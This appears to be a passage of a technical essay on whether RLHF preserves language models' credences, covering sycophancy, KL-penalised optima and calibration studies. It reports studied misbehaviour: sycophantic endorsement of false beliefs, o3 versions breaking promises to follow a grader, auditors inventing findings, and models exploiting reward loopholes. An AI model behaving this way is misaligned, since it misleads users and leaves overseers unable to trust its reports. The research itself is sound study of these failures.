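Wishful inference and flattery can each occur without the other. If every reviewer is honest, the same reward raises both the probability of the reply "sound" and the probability that the plan is sound from 20% to 65%. If the prompt describes a fatal flaw, the plan can't be sound, so wishful inference is impossible. The probability that the reviewer is a flatterer then rises from 10% to 45%, and the probability of the reply "sound" rises with it.

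We can't tell from the frequency of the reply which effect produced it. A model would write "sound" 74% of the time if it still gave the plan a 20% chance of being sound but played a flatterer with probability 68%, or if it played a flatterer with the original 10% probability but gave the plan a 71% chance.

Long training should favour flattery if the model treats the reviewer as the same person throughout. Each plan is sound or flawed independently of the others, but the reviewer's character stays the same. Suppose one reviewer assesses five plans in a single text, calls them all sound, and earns the reward each time. Each assessment multiplies the odds that the reviewer is a flatterer by 3.2, raising them from 1:9 to about 40:1. Each plan's probability of being sound ends at only 21%, because a flatterer would praise it even if it were flawed. On the persona selection model, in which training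 episodes are evidence about one Assistant, raters who always like good news would therefore mostly teach the model to flatter. A model that fitted each prompt separately would keep each plan's probability of being sound at 53%.

Several measurements could tell the two effects apart:

- Change the audience. If the user says that a rival wrote the plan and hopes to see it fail, a flatterer should switch to "flawed", whereas a wishful estimate should stay high.
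- Ask for a decision that depends on the plan. If the plan is for a bridge, a model that really gives it a 53% chance should set aside less money for repairs than one that gives it 20%.
- Read the estimate from the model's activations with a probe, and check that changing it changes such decisions.

The coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, resembles the first of these. The model leaned towards the outcome it preferred while continuing the user's own text, when it had nobody to flatter.

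### Where the confusion disappears

The same arithmetic gives sensible results when the reward depends on the truth. If the rater knows that the plan is flawed and rewards the reply "flawed", the probability of the reply "sound" falls from 28% to 5%, the probability of a sound plan from 20% to under 4%, and the probability of a flatterer from 10% to under 2%. If the rater knows that the plan is sound, the figures match those in the table, but the rise from 20% to 53% is now justified. Flatterers gain here because they happen to be right, but they lose on the 80% of plans that are flawed.

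An automatic check can replace the knowledgeable rater, as long as it checks the right thing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if such a check still favours agreement with the user, the developers have specified it wrongly.

Their main result concerns sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, and covers any KL-penalised optimum. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that agree, m₀ the average over those that don't, and Z the average over all replies. Then the probability of agreement changes by

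p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

For the reply "sound", this is 0.28 × 0.72 × 6.39/2.79, or 0.46, which is the rise from 28% to 74%. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. This can happen even if corrections score higher on average, because the exponential gives a few flattering replies with very high scores much more weight.

Shapira and colleagues infer that a reference model is almost immune if it is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only if the penalty is fairly strong. If the reference model agrees with the user 1% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than for correcting them, the optimal policy agrees 7% of the time when the penalty coefficient β is 0.5, but 99.6% of the time when β is 0.1.

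### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence on whether real raters resemble those in the plan example. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, then fitted a model that used these features to predict which reply people had chosen. Whether a reply matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

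"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much a knowledgeable judge would help. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic and had a judge choose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply chosen by the reward model was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, this fell to about 25%, presumably the cases where none of the replies corrected the user. Much of the sycophancy therefore came from the reward model's choices,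 but even an ideal judge can't choose an honest reply if the model never writes one.

Reward doesn't explain all sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms increased during it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised finetuning probably contributed too.

Raters look less biased in a larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. Across three sets of human comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. For invalid moral claims the datasets conflicted, with raters favouring agreement by 23.4 points in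 one and disfavouring it by 2.3 points in another. Approval therefore carries some information about truth, but how much depends on who the raters are and what they judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model might still learn a general link between agreement and reward from data in which users are mostly right.

Many developers now use other language models as raters, and the instructions for these judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" favored replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. After 1,000 steps of training, small Llama models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. The difference had the same sign for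 all 20 values, but it was small given that the researchers had chosen the values to produce it.

### Whether models believe what they agree with

A model that endorses a false claim may believe it, may be flattering the user, or may not know the answer. Sharma and colleagues ruled out ignorance in a test with 15 famous poems. Each of five assistants could name the right poet when asked, but when a user attributed a poem to someone else and requested an analysis, the assistants often repeated the wrong name without comment. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise builds its test of sycophancy only from facts that a model judges correctly.

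*BrokenMath* (2025), which tests models by asking them to prove false theorems, also tries to rule out the possibility that a model attempts a proof because it believes the theorem. The researchers asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite statements, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. A firm belief in the false theorems can't explain both results. But the model may have had no view at all, since following the instruction would explain both.

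Changing the audience gives stronger evidence of flattery. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models thousands of questionable claims, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user supposedly making them. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a different person's profile changed little. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A wishful belief about a claim should appear whether or not the model knows who is asking. But a base model's forecast would also change with the profile, because people write differently for different readers, so post-training may not be the cause.

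### Claims and beliefs before and after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compares what a model says with what it seems to believe, before and after RLHF. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. In the main experiment, an assistant helps a customer choose among products. The customer wants a particular feature but can see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out, and recorded how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had it.

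The table below shows how training Llama-3-8B for immediate customer satisfaction changed its claims. The last column is the conditioning formula's result if claiming the feature earns 3β more reward than not claiming it, whatever the truth.

| Assistant's information | Claimed before RLHF | Claimed after RLHF | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 99% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 84% |
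| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 73% |

The value 3β was chosen to fit, and the formula strictly applies to single prompts rather than averages. Still, one value fits all three rows fairly well. Approval would produce roughly this pattern if it did not depend on the truth, as one would expect when customers can't see the features.

When the assistant's information lists the feature as absent, there is little room for wishful inference, so the rise in false claims from 11.8% to 67.9% looks like flattery. The odds of a false claim grew somewhat more when the information was missing, and Liang and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. Wishful inference could explain it, but so could the lack of contrary information for the assistant to override.

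Liang and colleagues measured belief separately by asking the model the same thing as a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between this probability and whether the model makes the claim. It is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

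That conclusion favours flattery over wishful inference, but the index is imperfect. Its measure of belief is also an output of the trained model, although a quiz question offers less opportunity to please a customer. The index also rises when a model starts making claims at lower levels of confidence. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it asserts everything it considers more than 50% likely, the index is 0.13. If it asserts everything above 5%, the index is 0.62, even though its beliefs still fully determine what it asserts. RLHF may therefore have lowered the threshold for making a claim without making the model indifferent to truth. The table partly supports this, since even after training the model claimed absent features less often than present ones.

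### Beliefs about the grader

If training teaches a model to seek approval, its behaviour should depend on what it believes will be approved. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones; in the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how models behave, so imitation can't explain a difference between the copies.

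Early trials that described only one party's wishes showed why two opposed preferences were needed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, and inferred that the leadership must want it too. It had treated one party's approval as evidence about something else, much as in wishful inference, though here the inference was not unreasonable. Stating both parties' preferences prevents the model from inferring one from the other.

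Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

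In at least some of these cases, the late version wrote in its reasoning that the leadership regarded broken promises as failures, then broke its promise anyway. It distinguished what the grader approved from what its developers wanted, and followed the grader. This fits the choice view, in which a policy needs accurate beliefs to earn reward. It also fits a version of the conditioning view in which training has selected a character who seeks approval.

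The experiment varied beliefs about what the grader wants, so it doesn't show whether a model's estimate of a plan's soundness survives training. It also covers only one training run. Both sets of invented documents had the side effect of making the early version break its promise less often than before.

### Can a model keep its estimate of the truth?

These results suggest a general reply to the worry about approval: a model can learn what raters like while keeping its estimate of what is true. Keeping that estimate can help the model in training, because raters catch some false claims and the model may also learn from tasks with automatic checks, where only a correct answer earns reward. A model that came to believe every plan was sound would do worse with both the raters and the automatic checks.

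*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for the retained estimate inside twelve open models. It identified the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that respond most strongly when a model assesses a false statement, and those that respond most strongly when a user holds a false belief. The two sets overlapped by 40% to 87%, depending on the model. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So a signal that the user is wrong normally makes the model less likely to agree, and the model can still judge facts without these heads. When Meta revised the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell tenfold, but the two sets of heads still mostly overlapped. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*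 (Du, 2025) likewise found that the internal direction separating true statements from false ones is very similar in base and post-trained models.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found signs that more than the wording can change when a reasoning model drifts towards a user's wrong answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes of the activations detected the drift much better than the wording of the reasoning did. The paper suggests that the model may be suppressing its representation of the correct answer. In another model, Falcon, the sycophancy seemed to be mainly in the wording. However, a probe that predicts which answer is coming may be detecting the model's choice of answer rather than a change in its belief.

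Most of this evidence concerns questions with settled answers, such as trivia. A signal that marks a statement as false could survive training even if the model's probability that an uncertain plan is sound had risen from 20% to 53%. Wishful inference could distort estimates most when neither the model nor the rater knows the answer. A test of those cases would have to compare the model's estimates with how often such plans turn out to be sound.

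## Whether real training meets the theorem's conditions

The wishful estimate of 53% for a plan with a 20% chance of being sound is a prediction about the conditioned distribution, so a chat model will show it only if training produces that distribution. Fan lists three conditions for the theorem: β is above zero, the reward has an upper limit, and the reference model gives some probability to every reply the trained policy could give. The derivation also assumes one fixed reference model, one fixed reward, and training that reaches the optimum. Published recipes depart from several of these conditions.

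### A prior that imitation has already changed

In RLHF the reference model is usually the SFT model, as it was for InstructGPT. The optimal chat model therefore keeps the SFT model's odds between equally rewarded replies, and these odds may differ from the base model's. Suppose a base model picks the home team in 60% of its replies about tomorrow's match. Developers then fine-tune it on examples by writers who pick the home team 80% of the time because they write for local readers. Log loss on these examples is lowest at 80%, whatever the base model's figure was, and the KL penalty in RLHF then discourages the chat model from moving away from 80%.

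Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, whereas SFT with enough examples replaces the prior. The base model's forecast remains only where the examples are too few or too unlike the question to replace it. Fine-tuning on a model's own replies, after a check has removed the failures, is an exception. The replies that pass follow the original model's distribution conditioned on passing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all distributions whose replies always pass, this one is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

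### Recipes without a penalty

DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, three open recipes from 2025 for training reasoning models, set β to zero. Their rewards come from automatic checks of the final answer. Unlike a reward model, these checks don't become less accurate when the policy starts to write unfamiliar text, so one of the usual reasons for a KL penalty is weaker.

Without the penalty, however, the conditioned distribution is only one of many optima. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts, by method B in 20%, and fails in the rest. Conditioning on success gives A two thirds and B one third, but any other split between them earns the same reward. The split that training reaches depends on the algorithm, the starting weights and which attempts happen to be sampled.

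We can calculate the result for a very simple policy with one adjustable score per reply. Because A starts out twice as probable as B, the exact gradient of expected reward at first raises A's score twice as fast. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, it uses A in 88% of attempts and B in 11%. The odds of A over B have risen from 2:1 to about 8:1, although both replies earn the same reward. With endless training, A's share would approach 100%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from an alignment research group, calls one such effect of the starting point "rich-get-richer dynamics".

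Other algorithms can produce different results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcing correct answers made a model's output less varied, while training against wrong answers preserved its variety. Reading a credence from a model trained without a penalty therefore requires knowing how the training worked as well as what it rewarded.

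### Early stopping and moving references

PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction (often about 20%) since the model wrote the current batch of replies, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. This limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can end up from the reference model.

Developers also usually stop training before the optimum. A run that stops early would still produce a conditioned distribution, just with a larger β, if every update multiplied a reply's probability by a factor that depended only on its reward. But in the example with methods A and B, the factor also depends on how probable the reply already is.

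The reference model may also change during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's recent weights. Together with a better estimate of the penalty, this raised a small reasoning model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%, and another model's score on questions that require a search engine from 29.7% to 45.8%. Developers thus have a practical reason to give up the fixed prior.

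Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 70%, the answer's reward is 1 higher than that of the only other answer, and β is 1. The optimal model then gives it 86%. If developers make that model the new reference and repeat the process, the answer's odds grow by the same factor each round. After five rounds its probability is 99.7%, the same as after one round with β at 0.2. The first reference model is still the prior, but the stated β greatly understates how far training has moved from it. If the resets never end, the penalty doesn't limit how far the model can move from the first reference.

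### A different penalty from the one intended

Developers can't compute the KL divergence over every possible reply, so they estimate it from samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that common ways of doing this train the model on the wrong penalty. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways: through the ratio ρ = π(x)/π₀(x) for each reply, and through which replies the policy samples. Software that simply differentiates the estimate accounts only for the ratio. The effect depends on the estimate:

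| Estimate for one sampled reply | Average effect when differentiated |
|---|---|
| log ρ | No penalty, only noise |
| log ρ + 1/ρ − 1 | Penalises KL(reference model ‖ policy), the reverse of the intended divergence |
| ½(log ρ)² | The intended penalty |

The second estimate appears in the published pseudocode for GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek R1. Tang and Munos also name two open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, that such errors may affect. InstructGPT's training avoided the problem by subtracting the estimate from the reward instead of differentiating it.

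The reversed penalty has its own optimum:

π(x) = β·π₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take a reference model that gives two answers 70% and 30%, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.1. The intended penalty leaves the second answer with 0.002%, and the reversed one leaves it with 2.8%. The factor β/(λ − r(x)) isn't a likelihood, because λ depends on the reference model's probabilities, and a likelihood can't depend on the prior. But two replies with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. The property that would let a credence survive therefore doesn't require the exact Bayesian formula.

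In a small test with 100 possible actions, Tang and Munos found that training with the second estimate approached this other optimum. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the intended and reversed penalties led to similar rewards at the same distance from the reference model. This was probably because the model stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They suspect that longer runs could separate the results. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, which started far from its teacher, the second estimate did little to reduce the intended divergence.

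For long replies, many training recipes also use a different penalty from the theorem's. In the theorem, the penalty on each token covers all the divergence that follows it, whereas these recipes penalise each token only for its own. In the ideal case, training with this token-level penalty converges to a policy that multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(Q/β), where Q is the average reward that follows under the trained policy. This resembles the step-by-step version of Fan's scheme, which only approximates conditioning on the finished reply. Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-level penalty for reasoning models, because they found that the theoretically correct one doesn't help when chains of thought are long and rewards are reliable.

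### A reward that optimisation can exploit

The theorem also holds for a flawed reward model. When β is small, the optimal policy can exploit the flaw in most of its replies, even if the reference model very rarely does. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's replies to a prompt exploit the flaw and score 1 point higher than all the others. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives such replies 69% of the time.

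A real training run may never find the exploits. If training samples 64 replies to the prompt, as Shenfeld and colleagues did in their experiments, the chance that any of them is an exploit is 0.6%, and a reply that the model never samples earns no reward. The chat model could be more honest than the theorem's optimum only because training sampled too few replies to find the exploits.

Models do find more common exploits. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, but both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. A high probability that such an auditor will call a model dangerous may show only that accusations were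 rewarded in training. Having a judge compare two investigations worked better, although Rosu and Wang also had to include harmless models in training to prevent false accusations. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes deliberately built into four games.

### Staying close to the start without a penalty

Defenders of the conditioning view can reply that reinforcement learning may stay near its starting point even when β is zero. The model learns from replies it has just written (on-policy training), so each update reweights things it was already likely to say. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty. They compared the results with SFT on the same prompts, using replies from other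 models for mathematics and chemistry. Both methods produced similar gains on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning caused almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT caused much more, especially after training on mathematics. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity of the model's internal activations to those of the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means the same structure.

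Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network that learned to tell even from odd digits. In the image task, any even label was correct for an even digit, so many policies were equally good. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned the image network on labels drawn from its original distribution, conditioned on being correct. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The result supports their explanation but also suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the conditioned distribution.

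To find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. The two on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model than the two that learned from fixed examples, whether or not a method also trained against wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that, with a 0 or 1 reward, training without a penalty converges on the optimal policy closest to the starting model. If this applied to real training, recipes such as DAPO would end at a conditioned distribution. But in the proof, each update finds the current distribution over correct replies and fits the policy to it fully, which would keep the odds of methods A and B at 2 to 1. Ordinary gradient training makes only a small part of that update before sampling again, so the odds can drift to 8 to 1. The proof allows incomplete updates only if their errors have a finite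 total, and in the example with A and B the total grows without limit. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that neural networks generally don't have the geometry the proof requires.

On-policy training doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point either. In one experiment with a Llama model, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the distance depended on how the training objective combined the reward across tokens. Summing it pushed the model towards short, typical replies and produced a KL divergence of 0.91. Averaging it per token kept replies near their original length, with a divergence of 0.14.

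*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives the defence more support. It found that reinforcement learning changed internal features gradually and only slightly across several models. The changes were mostly to formatting features in the late layers. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from training.

A model can stay close to its starting point on average and still lose its original credence on a particular question. A move from 70% to 99% adds little to the KL divergence, and a model can make that move on some questions while barely changing on others. The Qwen model had also already been post-trained, so the experiments show that it stayed close to an earlier chat model, but not whether it stayed close to its base model.

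### Which traits training favours

The theorem concerns the probabilities of replies, but different internal strategies can produce the same replies in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as one of these strategies, more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

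In a simplified example, each training environment has a local habit that earns reward only there and starts with a probability of 1 in 100. A general habit of seeking reward works in every environment but starts at 1 in 10,000. Training in a single environment multiplies the weight of both by about 3,000, so the local habit stays 100 times as common. If developers spread the same amount of training over ten environments, each local habit gets a tenth of the updates, and its weight roughly doubles. The general habit's weight still grows by a factor of 3,000, which makes it about 13 times as common as the local habit in each environment. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where greater variety can compensate for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

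This resembles Bayesian updating in that training multiplies each trait's prior weight by a factor, but the factor depends on reward, not truth. If reward-seeking becomes common enough, the probability of an answer may mainly reflect the model's prediction of what the grader will accept. The late versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had moved in this direction. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempted replication with the open model Olmo 3 that found no such effect of RLVR. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the training run.

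### Training methods and their priors

The optimum of each training method has a different relation to a prior:

| Training method | Is its optimum a conditioned distribution? | Of which prior? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on replies from other writers | No, it is the distribution of those replies | None |
| SFT on a model's own replies that pass a check | Yes | The model that wrote the replies |
| RLHF or DPO with a fixed reference model | Yes | The reference model, usually an SFT model |
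| Reinforcement learning with the reversed penalty | No, but equally rewarded replies keep their odds | The reference model supplies the odds |
| Reinforcement learning with a token-level penalty | Only approximately | The reference model |
| Reinforcement learning with reference resets | Yes, if every round reaches its optimum, but with a smaller effective β | The first reference model |
| RLVR without a penalty | The conditioned distribution is one of many optima | The starting model, if training reaches that optimum |
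| On-policy distillation from one teacher | Only if the teacher's distribution is one | The teacher's prior |

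## What the loss of calibration shows

Researchers seldom compare a chat model's probabilities with the optimal policy π*. They more often compare them with the model's accuracy, and they usually find that base models are well calibrated and chat models are overconfident. A model that had reached the conditioned distribution could show the same overconfidence, as would a coin caller who knows the exact odds, so this finding doesn't by itself show that post-training destroys credences.

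### The early comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on several big question sets, and calibration generally improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But a base model can be calibrated in one format and not in another. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

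In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a chat model made from the same base models with RLHF. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired them on three separate test sets. This divides the logarithm of every probability by 2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. In a choice between two answers, it turns 99% into 86% and 80% into 64%. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

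OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training.

Developers have published little of this kind since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers who test open models.

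### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to open questions, measuring confidence by the answer share. They prove that a calibrated model is one whose log loss no simple correction could lower. This is puzzling because the correction applies to whole answers, while a network sets the probabilities of only one token at a time.

To lower the share of its favourite answer from 70% to 60%, a model would have to make every reply that gives that answer less likely, however the reply is worded. If replies that begin with "It's" end in that answer more often than replies that begin with "Perhaps", the model has to lower the probability of "It's" as the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make such adjustments if it had, at each point in the reply, the probability that the reply will end in the favourite answer.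 They therefore expect calibration when a network can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds improvements this easy to learn.

They tested this prediction in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics, written reasoning followed by an answer.

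Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. This held for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

To check the mechanism, the researchers added a small trainable component to each of five Qwen base models and trained it to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Calibration was good where this component learned the distribution well and poor elsewhere.

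The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On such questions, as in the Sydney example, an accurate prediction of what people write can be false. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they had shown the model the possible answers.

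Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because pretraining and SFT use log loss and DPO doesn't. But it doesn't count against the conditioning view, because the optimum of DPO is a conditioned distribution with the SFT model as its prior.

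### Poor calibration without post-training

Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned in writing before answering. This is consistent with the theory, since a model that needs the reasoning to find the answer can't predict its answers in advance. These models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

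Suppose that, for each question in a set, 65% of a model's derivations reach the right answer and the rest contain scattered errors. A single reply then has a 65% chance of being right, so 65% is perfectly calibrated as confidence in one reply. But the most common answer is always right, so using 65% as confidence in that answer gives a calibration error of 0.35.

These models were poorly calibrated without any post-training, so poor calibration alone can't show that post-training has destroyed a credence. Post-training also doesn't always make models overconfident. When the post-trained models reasoned in writing, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

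### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Chat models usually receive questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, whereas base models receive plain text. This difference in format might explain some of the difference in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on MMLU with the base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, running each post-trained version with and without the template.

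| Model and format | Average calibration error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 0.193 | 0.080 | 0.384 |
| Post-trained model, chat template | 0.220 | 0.109 | 0.421 |

Post-training added 0.131 to the average error, and the template added another 0.027. The post-trained versions had gone through several stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage raised the error.

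The format had a larger effect when the researchers asked whether a given answer was right and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence. They presented the same answer either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When it appeared as the assistant's, confidence was 15.8 percentage points higher on average and the calibration error was 0.098 higher. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller increase in confidence, 7.6 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this effect "ownership bias".

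The researchers suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers had inserted each of the four options in turn. The probability of "true" may instead be partly a prediction of how the dialogue will continue, since speakers usually stand by what they have just said. On either explanation, a number that changes by 16 points with the apparent speaker is not simply a credence in the answer. The result also gives some reason to hope that the credence can be recovered, because presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without any retraining, sometimes to the level of the base model.

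Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that SFT often harms calibration, though the comparison of the three Mistral models might suggest otherwise. They fine-tuned three base models on each of three sets of example replies. On MMLU, the calibration error of Llama3-8B ranged from 0.038 to 0.113 depending on the examples, while that of the small Gemma2-2B was about 0.34 with all three sets. None of these models had learned from a reward, so overconfidence doesn't reliably show that a model has become a policy that chooses for reward.

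SFT uses log loss, which favours calibration only on text like the training examples, and MMLU questions may be quite different. Huang and colleagues add that fine-tuning can make a network's internal features less diverse, which may harm calibration on unfamiliar questions. Overfitting could also harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers usually stop training before the loss on new text begins to rise, and that image classifiers trained beyond that point can become badly overconfident.

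Label smoothing reduced the calibration error in every case. This method assigns the next token in a training example a probability of 90% rather than 100% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. With one set of training examples, the error of Llama3-8B fell from 0.050 to 0.012 and that of Gemma2-2B from 0.341 to 0.020, with almost no change in accuracy.

### How the conditioning formula produces overconfidence

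Suppose that a base model faces many questions with two possible answers, and gives answer A a probability of 70% on each. A is right on 70% of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated. KL-penalised training now gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't tell on which questions A is wrong, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. The expected reward is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for the alternative, and the optimal log-odds of A are

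ln(7/3) + 0.4/β

This gives A a probability of 78% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. A is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.08 and 0.29 respectively. The trained model has lost no information about the questions, and every step follows from the theorem that supports the conditioning view, so this kind of miscalibration can't refute that view. The choice view also predicts it, since a policy optimized for correct answers should give A as often as the penalty allows.

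For any credence c in A, the log-odds become ln(c/(1−c)) + (2c−1)/β. Both terms increase with c, so if the reward depends only on correctness, someone who knows β can calculate the 70% credence from the 99% probability.

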